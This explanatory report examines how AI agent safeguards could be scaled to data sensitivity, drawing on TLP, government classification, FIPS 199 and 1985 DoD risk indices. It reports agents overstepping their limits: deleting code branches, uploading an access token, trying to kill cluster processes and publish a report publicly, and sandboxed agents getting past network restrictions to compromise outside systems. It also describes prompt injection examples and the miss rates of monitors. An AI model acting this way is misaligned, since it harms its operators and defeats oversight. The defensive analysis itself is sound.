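# Matching AI agent safeguards to the sensitivity of the data an agent can reach

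## What are the safeguards, and what could they be scaled to?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a web search or an email program and reading their results until a task is done. Companies now connect agents to their documents, mailboxes and account systems, so one agent may handle both public web pages and personnel records. A safeguard is any limit or check on such an agent, from a restriction on what it can delete to a person who approves its emails. Safeguards take time and money and make the agent less useful, so whoever runs it has to decide how strong its safeguards should be and what that strength should depend on.

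Suppose a company's security team has an AI assistant that can read a public advisory about a software flaw, a report from a partner company, and a personnel file. The first two are marked under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels that show how widely security information may be shared. The advisory is marked TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may read it. The partner's report is marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT, so it must stay within the team's organisation. Only two people, Ana and Ben, may read the personnel file. The assistant can also search the web, send email and delete accounts. A member of the team asks it to email a client a summary of the advisory.

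### The agent loop

Ordinary software runs the loop around the model. It first sends the model a text containing the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a request for the software to read, send, change or delete something. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the software can carry out the request or refuse it. Most safeguards act at this point. If the call goes ahead, the software adds the result to the end of the text and sends the extended text back to the model. The security team's assistant might search for the advisory, fetch the page, send the email and then write a closing message, which ends the loop.

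A model's context window is all the text it receives at one step, though engineers also use the term for the limit on that text's length. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, builds this text. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, followed by the latest tool's output, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the text grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version meant to preserve what the model had understood so far. A personnel file that the assistant opens at its third step is therefore still in the context window at its thirtieth, unless the text has been shortened, and some of the file may remain even then.

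Codex marks each piece of text with a role, such as developer or user, that indicates how much weight the model should put on it. But the model receives everything as one stream, and nothing in its construction forces it to treat a marked passage differently. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such markings as good engineering practice that falls short of a hard security boundary. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that this is because a language model has no separate categories for instructions and data, and only predicts the next token, a small piece of text.

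### Prompt injection, confidentiality and integrity

Prompt injection exploits that missing boundary. An attacker plants text in material the agent will read, and the text makes the agent act against its user's wishes. David C's example is a CV with a hidden instruction for a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. An attacker targeting the security team could add an instruction to the advisory's web page for any AI that reads it to attach the newest personnel file to its next email.

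SQL injection, the older attack in David C's title, is similar in that text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately. David C thinks language models may never get an equivalent fix, and advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what those injections can do.

Recent models are much harder to fool. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a July 2026 test in which an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the company's automatic checks on. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with a comparable reviewer and 19.03% without one. However, Anthropic commissioned the test, and the attackers had tuned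 their texts against an earlier Claude model that was not among those tested. The result is therefore weaker evidence than if the attackers had kept adjusting their attacks and still failed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, conjectures that a persistent attacker will always get past defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data.

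In computer security, confidentiality means that information reaches only those allowed to have it. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, the US government's scheme for rating its own systems, defines integrity as guarding information against improper modification or destruction. Work on agents extends integrity to cover influence, so that data and actions have integrity if no untrusted source has shaped them. An injected line that makes the assistant email the personnel file violates integrity by shaping the assistant's action, and then violates confidentiality when the file reaches someone not allowed to have it.

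Data that is high-risk on one of the two properties is often low-risk on the other. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a search of a company database returns confidential, trusted data, while a search of the public web returns public, untrusted data. The same is true for the security team. The advisory contains no secrets but is the most likely way in for an attacker, while the personnel file contains secrets but is an unlikely way in. A sensitivity label marks only how secret something is or who may receive it, so it wouldn't flag the advisory as a risk.

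Agents also do damage without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from an internal log. In one, the company's coding agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of code. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning the agent took initiative its user had not intended.

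### What each safeguard costs

Permissions determine which tools an agent has and what it may do with them. The agent in the summary task could do its work without permission to delete accounts. It is harder to know in advance which permissions a task will need. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that a phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions once, whereas an agent's needs depend on what the user asks and change as the work goes on. Permissions that are too tight stop legitimate work. In Codex, changing the list of tools midway forces the model to process the conversation again, because Codex can reuse earlier computation only while the start of the prompt stays identical.

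Isolation keeps an agent, or part of one, away from things it could otherwise reach. A sandbox does this by blocking access to files and network connections on a computer. Anthropic describes its own sandbox as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Designers can also split material between separate context windows, so that a hostile web page never reaches the model that sends the email. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates this as effective, but says it adds complexity and makes the agent worse at combining sources. For example, if the personnel file has its own window, the assistant cannot easily answer a question from Ana that also concerns the partner's report.

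Sandboxes that share a resource can fail to isolate agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines an incident in which OpenAI was evaluating agents in separate sandboxes with some of the models' own safeguards turned off. The agents communicated with one another and got around network restrictions through a shared service for fetching software packages. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

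Flow rules govern where information may go once the agent has read it. Under information-flow control, software labels data, carries the labels through each computation and checks them before anything leaves. For the client's email, such a rule would permit text drawn from the advisory and block text drawn from the partner's report. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that flow control reduces completed tasks by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted injections. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL, a flow-control system from Google and ETH Zurich, on the same benchmark. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only about 30% of the harmless tasks. A much lighter defence, which marks untrusted text for the model, completed about 60% and scored about 65 out of 100 for security.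 The *AgentSys* figures come from a rival system's developers, who had reason to show CaMeL's weaknesses.

The designs differ even more in cost. *Kairos* (2026) cites a figure that CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens, the units of text that providers bill for, as an ordinary agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports model fees of $5.40 for CaMeL and $76.07 for Fides, Microsoft's flow-control agent, on 17 tasks that required operating a computer.

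A log lets people find out what happened, but it does not prevent anything by itself. David C expects attackers to need several tries, so a run of failed tool calls in the log may also reveal an attack early. The post suggests recording as much as the model's full input and output. Such a log would duplicate everything the agent read, so a log of the assistant's session could contain the personnel file, and anyone with access to the log could read it. Some of OpenAI's customers do not let the company retain their data. Partly to accommodate them, Codex resends the whole conversation with every request instead of referring to a stored copy.

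Monitoring means that a second system, usually another model, examines what the agent does and raises an alarm or blocks the action. Its main drawback is the extra computation needed to read the agent's actions. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a monitor that checked every action used 47,800 tokens per run. A version that checked only actions matching certain rules used 14,600, but it missed ten unsafe runs that the full check had caught. In five of those, the rules had skipped the action that showed the run was unsafe. Monitors also block acceptable actions and miss bad ones. Anthropic's blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees' agents and let through 17% of a set of real overeager actions, though the second figure is rough because the set held only 52 actions.

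Human approval slows work down. When an agent asks before every command and file change, its user cannot start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic reports that business customers who moved from approving each step to automatic checks merge about 25% more code changes, although the teams that switched may already have been more productive. Approval also demands users' attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see, which suggests that many have stopped reading them.

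One safeguard can reduce the need for another. Kolluri and colleagues compared an agent that needed approval for every consequential action with one that needed it only when an action failed a flow rule. Across the AgentDojo tasks that the agents completed, approvals fell from about 48 to 32, and the number of tasks completed did not fall. Most defences offer no such benefit. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 41 of them and found that 33 need extra computation and 10 need a person to step in. Most cannot handle tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent has just read.

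Applying every safeguard at its strongest would therefore make the security team's assistant close to useless. A person would approve the search, the page and the email, a monitor would read each step, and a separate model would process the advisory, all to summarise a page that anyone can open. Safeguards that are too strict can also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off entirely, and Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that the constant requests had been pushing its engineers to do this.

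### Three ways to set the level

The most familiar basis for deciding when to tighten safeguards is the data's classification. Many documents already carry a label, and software can check it without understanding the task. The assistant would then work freely with the advisory, under some restrictions with the partner's report, and under the heaviest restrictions with the personnel file.

The level of safeguards could instead depend on what the agent's tools are allowed to do. An agent that can only read would need little supervision, and one that can delete accounts would need a lot, whatever documents are involved. Some products already work roughly this way. Kolluri and colleagues report that GitHub's Copilot Chat runs read-only tools without asking and requires the user's approval for the rest. This approach is simple to enforce because developers know what each tool does before the agent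 starts.

The third candidate is the stakes of the task, meaning how much harm an action could do and how hard it would be to undo. Stakes come closest to what people worry about, but they are the hardest of the three to assess automatically. Anthropic gives the example of sending code to a repository, a shared store for a project's files. A command that is routine when the repository is the team's own would leak the code if the repository were public.

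Two incidents that Anthropic's monitor stopped inside the company show how the possible bases for scaling safeguards can give different results. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, it tried to kill the processes on roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

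Scaling safeguards to classification would put strict ones around the report, if someone had labelled it, and hardly any around the deletions, since killing a process discloses no secret. If the agent acted through a command line, as coding agents usually do, scaling to permissions would give both actions the same safeguards as a command that lists the files in a folder. Both actions look serious when judged by their stakes, but the harm from publishing the report depends on what was in it, so judging the stakes also requires considering the data's sensitivity.

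The client's email is a milder case, but the three still lead to different levels of safeguards. Light safeguards would suit the advisory, which is public. Heavy ones would suit the assistant's ability to delete accounts, even though this task never calls for a deletion. The stakes depend on what the email contains, since a second email can correct a poor summary, but nobody can recall the partner's report from a client's inbox. The report could end up there if the assistant has opened it in the same session. When both documents are in the context window, the model may mix them, so a cautious rule has to restrict the summary as tightly as the report.

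## What do sensitivity labels tell the person or system that receives them?

The TLP:AMBER+STRICT label on the partner's report limits who may receive it. The security team still has to decide whether to encrypt the report, who should approve an email that quotes it, and what checks to put on an assistant that opens it. Government classification and the ratings that US agencies give their computer systems settle more of these questions, though their designers did not have agents in mind.

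### The Traffic Light Protocol

Teams that respond to computer attacks had used TLP for years before their international association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), published version 1.0 in August 2016. Version 2.0 followed in August 2022, and FIRST lists it as current. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* sets these boundaries:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only. They may not pass it to anyone else, and information shared at a meeting stays with the people who were there.
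- TLP:AMBER may go to people who need to know it in the recipient's organisation and among its clients, meaning those who receive cybersecurity services from it.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT may go to people who need to know it in the recipient's organisation, and no further.
- TLP:GREEN may go to peers and partner organisations in the recipient's community, but not over public channels. If the source hasn't defined the community, it means the cybersecurity and defence community.
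- TLP:CLEAR may go to anyone, subject to copyright.

The 2022 revision added AMBER+STRICT and renamed WHITE as CLEAR. Some groups still use the old labels. FS-ISAC, a network through which financial firms share threat information, includes WHITE but not AMBER+STRICT in its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*. Software that checks labels may therefore have to recognise both sets.

A recipient who wants to share something more widely than its label allows needs explicit permission from the source. The source can also add restrictions that recipients must follow, so a program that reads only the label's colour can miss part of the rule. An agent that forwards a document with its original label can also let the recipient share it more widely than the source permitted. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, advises an organisation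 that passes TLP:AMBER information to a client to re-mark it TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Otherwise the client could pass it to its own clients, and they to theirs.

TLP specifies almost no safeguards. FIRST did not design it to cover handling or encryption, and says it is not a formal classification scheme. In version 1.0, FIRST advised people to exchange TLP:RED information verbally or in person in most circumstances, but it dropped that advice in version 2.0. TLP is also not legally binding. CISA assumes that the source and the recipient have already agreed to protect what they share. Two companies could both comply with TLP:AMBER+STRICT while one kept a report in an encrypted store and the other left it in a folder that every employee can open.

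The label also restricts sharing more than use. Under CISA's guide, a recipient may use TLP:AMBER+STRICT information to protect an outside organisation, as long as it doesn't share the information. The security team's assistant could use the partner's report to block an attack on the client but not quote the report in the client's email. A rule that stopped the assistant from doing anything for the client once it had opened the report would be stricter than TLP requires.

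### Classification by damage

US classification levels are based on the harm a leak would do. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels. Information is Confidential if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official who sets the level must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level if there is significant doubt. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something new.

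The order still appears to be in force. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system, called the order's requirements current in September 2025 (ISOO, 2025). A year later, Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, linked to the order as the basis of US classification.

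To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance for its level, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know, so the level alone does not determine who may read it. A clearance is an official decision that a person can be trusted with material at that level, and a need to know means that the person's official work requires this particular information. Some material is also held in compartments, which are separately controlled programmes that a Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to.

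An agent that inherits all of its user's access can reach data that the user is cleared to read but the task does not require. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to summarise the public advisory. She is cleared to read the personnel file, so the assistant can open it under her account, but the task does not require it. Under the need-to-know standard, the assistant should not have access to the file during that task.

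Unlike TLP, classification comes with safeguards. The order and its directives govern how agencies store, transmit and destroy classified material, and agencies must handle it on systems that prevent unauthorised access and preserve its integrity. But the classification level measures only the damage that disclosure could cause. Public operating instructions for a dangerous machine would be unclassified, even if a false instruction in them could cause great harm.

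The order also has rules for summaries, which people often ask agents to write. Anyone who extracts or summarises classified information must carry the relevant markings into the new document. If it draws on several sources, it must list them and use the latest of their declassification dates. The rules are written for a person, who must be identified by name and position or by a personal identifier, and trained at least every two years. An agent could copy the markings, but a person would still have to be responsible for them. Nearly all classification decisions are derivative, meaning that they carry over existing markings in this way. In 2017, the last year for which the Knight First Amendment Institute has government-wide counts, officials made 58,501 original classification decisions and about 49 million derivative ones, so one wrong original decision can spread to many documents.

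Classified information stays classified under the order even after it leaks. An agent that labels data by location would mark a Secret document as public if it found the document on a public website.

The UK has classified government information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET since April 2014, and the Cabinet Office kept these levels when it revised the policy in 2023. OFFICIAL covers most of what the government produces. SECRET is for material whose compromise could, for example, seriously damage military capabilities or international relations, and TOP SECRET is for material whose compromise could cost many lives or threaten the country's security. Each level has its own baseline of personnel, physical and technical protection. Staff can mark OFFICIAL material SENSITIVE to show that it needs more care, but this does not create a fourth level. A personnel file and a routine memo could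 both be OFFICIAL, so an ordinary department could not tell from the level alone which one its agent should treat more carefully.

### Rating more than secrecy

FIPS 199, NIST's rating standard, covers harms that a secrecy label leaves out. A US agency gives each type of information separate ratings for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability (timely and reliable access). Each rating is low if the loss would have a limited adverse effect on individuals or on the agency's operations or assets, moderate if the effect would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. The standard does not apply to classified information or to national security systems.

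One of NIST's examples is a power plant whose control system holds live sensor readings and routine administrative data. Nobody would be harmed by reading the sensor data, so confidentiality does not apply to it, but false or missing readings could be disastrous, so integrity and availability are both high. The administrative data is low on all three. The system takes the higher rating for each property:

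{(confidentiality, low), (integrity, high), (availability, high)}

Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the system's overall level is the highest of the three. This is a form of high-water mark, the rule that a system takes the most restrictive label of anything it has held. The plant's system is therefore rated high, and that rating determines which of three baselines, or starting sets of controls, applies from NIST's catalogue. For example, all but the low baseline require a backup site where the agency can resume processing. Only the high baseline requires evidence strong enough to stop people from falsely denying actions they took. Agencies then adjust the baseline to fit the system, and can relax a control that serves only a lower-rated property.

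FIPS 199 comes closer than the other schemes to measuring stakes, but its integrity rating can mislead someone deciding how to protect an agent. The rating measures how much harm would follow if someone corrupted the data, not how likely the data is to be corrupt already. A security team might correctly rate a news page low for integrity because little depends on its accuracy, but the page could still carry a prompt injection, and the rating would give no warning of it.

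| Scheme | Who sets the label | What it measures | Whom it binds | Does it prescribe controls? | Does it cover damage to data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLP 2.0 | The source of the information | How far recipients may share it | Recipients, by agreement | No | No |
| US classification | An authorised official; people who reuse the material carry the label forward | Damage to national security from disclosure | Federal agencies and people with authorised access | Yes, through the order and its directives | Not in the level, though systems must preserve integrity |
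| UK classification | Whoever creates the information | Likely harm from compromise, and the threats to defend against | Government staff and contractors | Yes, a baseline for each level | Partly, since compromise can include loss or misuse, but one label covers everything |
| FIPS 199 | The agency responsible for the information or system | Harm from losing confidentiality, integrity or availability | US federal agencies | Yes, through FIPS 200 and NIST's catalogue | Yes, with separate ratings |

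None of the four labels reflects who is using the system, whereas a 1985 US Defense Department risk index compared the data's classification with the users' clearances.

### Does an AI system count as a recipient?

When the assistant opens the partner's report, the text may reach the model, the provider and a stored memory. The model keeps nothing it reads unless someone later trains it on the text. The provider, the company whose computers run the model, may store what customers send. A stored memory is text that the agent saves and loads again in later sessions, perhaps for another user.

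FIRST does not appear to have ruled on whether any of these is a recipient under TLP. Its standard describes sharing between people and organisations, and leaves the designers of automated exchanges to work out how to apply the labels. The closest case is a company that supplies an outsourced service, and the published readings of TLP:AMBER conflict on it. Under CISA's guide, an organisation may not pass AMBER information to its own service providers without the source's permission, whether they provide cybersecurity or something unrelated such as a website. FS-ISAC allows it if the provider has a contractual duty of confidentiality and the sharing serves to reduce risks to the member. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *TLP 2.0* lets agencies share AMBER information with contractors who provide them with cybersecurity services.

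If a model provider is like any other service provider, CISA's reading would require the security team to ask its partner before using an outside company's model to process the report. The team would not need to ask if the model ran on its own computers. A fair objection is that many organisations already keep their email and documents on a cloud company's servers. If such storage counts as sharing, they may break the rule whenever an AMBER report arrives by email. The objection is weaker when the model provider's staff can read what customers send, or when the provider trains new models on it.

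In the first half of 2023, the European Union's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, recommended in *Security Guidance 23-002* that EU institutions put only TLP:CLEAR data into public commercial models. The terms of such services often allowed the provider to store prompts and train on them, so CERT-EU said users should assume that anything they typed would become public. It considered models on an institution's own hardware, or under negotiated terms, much safer. The European Commission had already cleared Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service for sensitive unclassified data, on terms that kept prompts inside the EU and out of training. On this approach, the provider's terms matter more than the fact that a model reads the text.

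Australia takes a similar position on routine government information, which it labels OFFICIAL. The Department of Home Affairs' *Policy Advisory* of October 2025 allows agencies to use this information with generative AI from OpenAI, Anthropic or a list of certified hosting companies. Any other provider first needs an assessment of whether a foreign owner or government could influence it. Australia's Finance Department ties the choice of tool more closely to the label. Under its 2026 guidance, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*, which AI tool staff may use depends on the classification of the data rather than the task.

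A US case shows what happens when staff and officials have not settled what a label tells them. In summer 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, reportedly uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* reports that the documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only", and that the Department of Homeland Security reviewed whether the upload had exposed government information. CISA said that Gottumukkala had permission for short-term, limited use of the tool. In a letter to Gottumukkala, Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents, a step that would make sense only if the company might still hold them.

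A model cannot hold a US security clearance or sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the natural reading is that it is part of the computer system handling the classified information. Anyone who can see its inputs or outputs is then a recipient, who must have a clearance and a need to know. The UK also distinguishes cleared people from approved systems, which supports this reading. In March, ISOO (2026) issued a notice on using AI with classified information and with controlled unclassified information, a US category for material that is sensitive but not classified. ISOO observed that agencies often adopt AI faster than anyone can write policies for managing the risks.

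FIPS 199 does not define recipients. An agency using it would treat the provider's servers and the stored memory as parts of a system, rate the information they hold, and check that they have the matching controls. This avoids the argument over whether a model "receives" anything, but the standard doesn't list who may see the output.

A stored memory can break the rules even when everyone accepts the provider. If the assistant saves a note about the personnel file and loads that note in a session with a colleague other than Ana or Ben, that colleague has received the information. A memory of a TLP:RED document would reach too many people even if only a small team shared it, unless every member had received the original.

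### How models respond to labels

In most agents, a label at the top of a document enters the context window as ordinary text, and the model may or may not act on it. Mahapatra (2026), in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, tested this with ten invented customer records. Each record had three versions, one with a header marking it confidential and internal, one with no header, and one with the header "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE". The versions were otherwise identical and included a name, contact details, an internal note and a login credential. A model read the record and then either sent a message to an outside agent or stopped. Its instructions forbade it to send sensitive content without authorisation. Mahapatra ran each version four times on four models and counted the messages that repeated any of six values word for word.

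| Model | Confidential header | No header | Public header |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The confidential header made little or no visible difference, but the test could hardly have detected one because the models already disclosed almost nothing from unlabelled records. The public header had a large effect on Claude, mostly by changing whether it sent a message. Luna sent a message in nearly every run, whatever the header, and usually left the values out. The count would also miss messages that paraphrased the record, and a single decision about an invented customer is very different from a full working session.

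The models were arguably right to share a record marked as public. The danger is that the header is easy to add. Anyone who can edit the top of a record may be able to release its contents, by mistake or on purpose, without planting any instruction for the model. Software could also add a public label by following the rules. CISA tells people in a conversation to treat information as TLP:CLEAR when the speaker gives no label, so a transcription tool that applied this default would mark an unguarded remark about a colleague as fit for anyone to read.

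## How has data sensitivity been turned into required safeguards before?

In 1985 the US Defense Department's Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, published a method for deciding how secure a computer had to be. Officials compared the classification of the computer's data with the clearances of its users, and the gap between them determined the class of system they needed. The center wrote the method for large computers that many people shared. An agent that reads both secret files and strangers' email has a similar gap between the sensitivity of its data and the trust placed in the people whose messages it reads.

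### The risk index

The Center had defined the classes in August 1983, in a set of criteria known as the Orange Book. They run from D, for systems that fail evaluation, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Higher classes require more security features, such as audit trails and labels, and more assurance, meaning evidence that the features work. But the Orange Book did not specify which class a particular installation needed.

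The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985), also known as CSC-STD-003-85, supplied the missing rule. Officials rate the most sensitive data on the system and the clearance of the least-cleared user, then subtract:

risk index = data rating − clearance rating

Slightly simplified, the ratings are:

| Rating | Least-cleared user | Most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No clearance | Unclassified |
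| 1 | No clearance, but authorised to see sensitive unclassified information | Sensitive but unclassified |
| 2 | Confidential | Confidential |
| 3 | Secret | Secret |
| 4 | Top Secret, after a background investigation | Secret, with one category |
| 5 | Top Secret, after a special background investigation | Top Secret, or Secret with several categories |
| 6 | Top Secret, with access to one category | Top Secret, with one category |
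| 7 | Top Secret, with access to several categories | Top Secret, with several categories |

A category is an extra restriction, such as a compartment, and it raises the data's rating only if some users lack access to it. Without categories, Top Secret data is rated two points higher than Secret data because its loss would do much more damage. If the user's rating equals or exceeds the data's, the index is 1 if some users lack access to a category and 0 otherwise.

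The class also depends on whether the system's environment is open or closed. In a closed environment, the people who write and maintain the applications have sufficient clearances, and control over changes keeps malicious code out both before and during use. Any other environment is open. Most systems were in open environments, according to a companion volume, the DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985), which gives these minimum classes:

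| Class | Main requirements it adds | Index, open | Index, closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | Individual accounts, access lists that can single out one user, an audit trail | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | Labels on data, and access rules that compare labels with clearances | 1 | 1 |
| B2 | A formal policy model, carefully structured enforcement code, defences against covert channels (hidden routes that violate the policy) | 2 | 2–3 |
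| B3 | Enforcement code that checks every access, resists tampering and is small enough to analyse | 3 | 4 |
| A1 | The same functions as B3, with formal verification of the design | 4 | 5 |
| None adequate | Physical, personnel or administrative protection as well | 5–7 | 6–7 |

If a system holds Secret data and all its users have Secret clearances, the index is 3 − 3 = 0, and class C2 is enough. The computer only has to separate users who have different needs to know, but everything it produces must carry the system's highest label until an authorised person has checked it. If every user also has a need to know everything on the system, there is no minimum class.

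If some users of the same system have no clearance, the index is 3 − 0 = 3. The system must then meet class B3 in an open environment or B2 in a closed one.

With Top Secret data and uncleared users, the index is 5. The Center considered securing such a system in an open environment to be beyond the technology of the time. Its two documents differ on closed environments. The table in *Computer Security Requirements* also lists this case as beyond the technology of the time, while the rationale allows a class A1 system.

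These classes are all minimums. The rationale suggests a higher class for a system that holds a lot of its most sensitive data or has many users with the lowest clearance. It also acknowledges that the mission's importance and the threat's severity affect risk. The Center left both out of the calculation because officials could apply the index uniformly without them. Companies have a similar reason to scale an agent's safeguards to data labels, since a label is easier to check than the stakes of a task.

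### Who counts as a user

The result depends heavily on who the users are, and the Center defined "users" broadly. The term includes everyone with a direct connection to the system. It also includes anyone who receives the system's output or supplies its input, unless a responsible person reliably reviews that material for classification.

In one example from the rationale, a system in an open environment holds Secret data, and its least-cleared users have Confidential clearances, so the index is 1 and class B1 is enough. The system then produces a report that may be unclassified. If someone forwards it to uncleared people without a review, those people become indirect users, the index rises to 3, and B1 is no longer enough.

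Under this definition, anyone who can email an agent that reads email would count as a user. A stranger needs only the address to send the agent text, and usually nobody reviews the text first. Because the stranger has no clearance, the clearance rating falls to 0.

Suppose the personnel file is the only sensitive item the security team's assistant can reach. The Center listed personnel records among sensitive unclassified data, which it rated 1. If only Ana and Ben use the assistant, and it takes no outside input, the index is 0 and class C2 is enough. Once the assistant reads email from strangers, the index is 1 and the system must meet B1. Under C2, anyone with access to a file may be able to pass that access on, whereas B1 adds rules that depend on the data's label and the recipient's authorisation.

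The jump is larger with classified data. An office whose staff all have Secret clearances could give an agent access to its Secret files on a C2 system. If the agent also reads outside email, the index rises from 0 to 3. The environment would probably count as open too, however carefully the office had vetted the developers. The rationale treats an environment as open if the interface lets users do so much that nobody can stop them from entering malicious logic. A planted instruction is not software in the 1985 sense, but it can have the same effect as malicious logic. The system would therefore need to meet B3, even though the staff and the classification of the files had not changed.

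This reading stretches the definition in one respect, because the Center wanted a person to review input for its classification, and an email could pass that review while hiding an instruction to the agent. A later directive, the Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems (AISS)* (1988), fits more closely. It made the risk-index procedure department policy, dropped the distinction between open and closed environments, and referred to review for "content or classification". It also defined users as people or processes, which could include the agent itself.

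The directive gives no special rating for a process, which cannot undergo a background investigation. An agent could be given the clearance of the person it works for, but if a stranger's email can steer the agent, the lowest clearance of anyone whose unreviewed text it has read would be safer.

### What users can do

The index makes no distinction between an uncleared person who receives a printed bulletin and one who can run programs on the computer. Two Navy specialists objected to this in 1985, when the scheme was still a draft. Landwehr and Lubbes, in *Determining Security Requirements for Complex Systems with the Orange Book*, argued that a rule that ignores what users can do has to assume the worst, namely that they can all write and run their own programs. They proposed scoring three more factors:

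| Score | Local processing | Communication path | User capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive-only terminal | One-way, with messages stored and forwarded | Receives fixed output |
| 2 | Interactive terminal with fixed functions | Two-way, with messages stored and forwarded | Submits transactions |
| 3 | Programmable device, such as a personal computer | Live connection | Writes and runs programs |

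Local processing is what users can do with their own equipment, and user capability is what the main computer lets them do. The three scores add up to a system risk between 3 and 9. The one exception is an interactive terminal on a one-way link, which scores no more than a receive-only terminal because its user cannot send anything.

Landwehr and Lubbes kept the gap between data and clearance but called it data exposure. They then used a table to turn data exposure and system risk into an Orange Book class. These are some of its values for open environments, where a slash marks a borderline case:

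| Data exposure | System risk 3 | System risk 5 | System risk 7 | System risk 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C1 | C1 | C2 | C2 |
| 1 | C1/C2 | C2 | C2/B1 | B1 |
| 2 | C2 | B1 | B1 | B2 |
| 3 | B1 | B1/B2 | B2/B3 | B3/A1 |
| 4 | B2 | B3 | A1 | A1 |
| 5 | B3/A1 | A1 | Not feasible | Not feasible |

Landwehr and Lubbes set the table's values by judgement rather than measurement, working through examples and consulting existing guidance. They conceded that nobody can quantify risk precisely, but thought coarse scores were better than leaving the factors out.

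Their main example is an imaginary system that tracks ships. (An earlier version, *An Approach to Determining Computer Security Requirements for Navy Systems* (Landwehr and Lubbes, 1985), used the Navy's real Ocean Surveillance Information System.) The imaginary system holds Top Secret data in several compartments, which rates 7. Its analysts have access to all of the data, so their data exposure is 0. They use fixed-function terminals (2) over a direct connection (3) and submit transactions (2), which adds up to a system risk of 7. For that exposure and risk, the table gives C2.

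The system also sends reports to subscribers, some of whom have only a Secret clearance, which rates 3, so their data exposure is 4. But they have receive-only terminals on a one-way link and get fixed output, so their system risk is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the table gives B2. The stricter result applies to the whole system, so it must meet B2.

If the subscribers then replace their terminals with personal computers, local processing rises from 1 to 3 and system risk rises to 5, which requires B3. If they also get a live connection and permission to submit transactions, system risk becomes 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, which requires A1. The data and the clearances don't change, so the Center's index would be 4 at every stage, and its rule for open environments would have required A1 from the start.

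At a data exposure of 3, as with Secret data and uncleared users, the requirement is B1 if users receive fixed output at a receive-only terminal over a one-way link, and B3/A1 if they have a personal computer and a live connection and can program the host. Most of the increase comes from the equipment and the connection. If users already have a personal computer and a live connection, going from fixed output to full programming raises the requirement only from B2/B3 to B3/A1.

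Limiting what users can do can also make some systems feasible that otherwise would not be. Under the Center's rule for open environments, a system with Top Secret data and uncleared users was beyond the technology of the time. Landwehr and Lubbes's table allows such a system at B3/A1 if the uncleared users can only receive fixed output on the simplest equipment.

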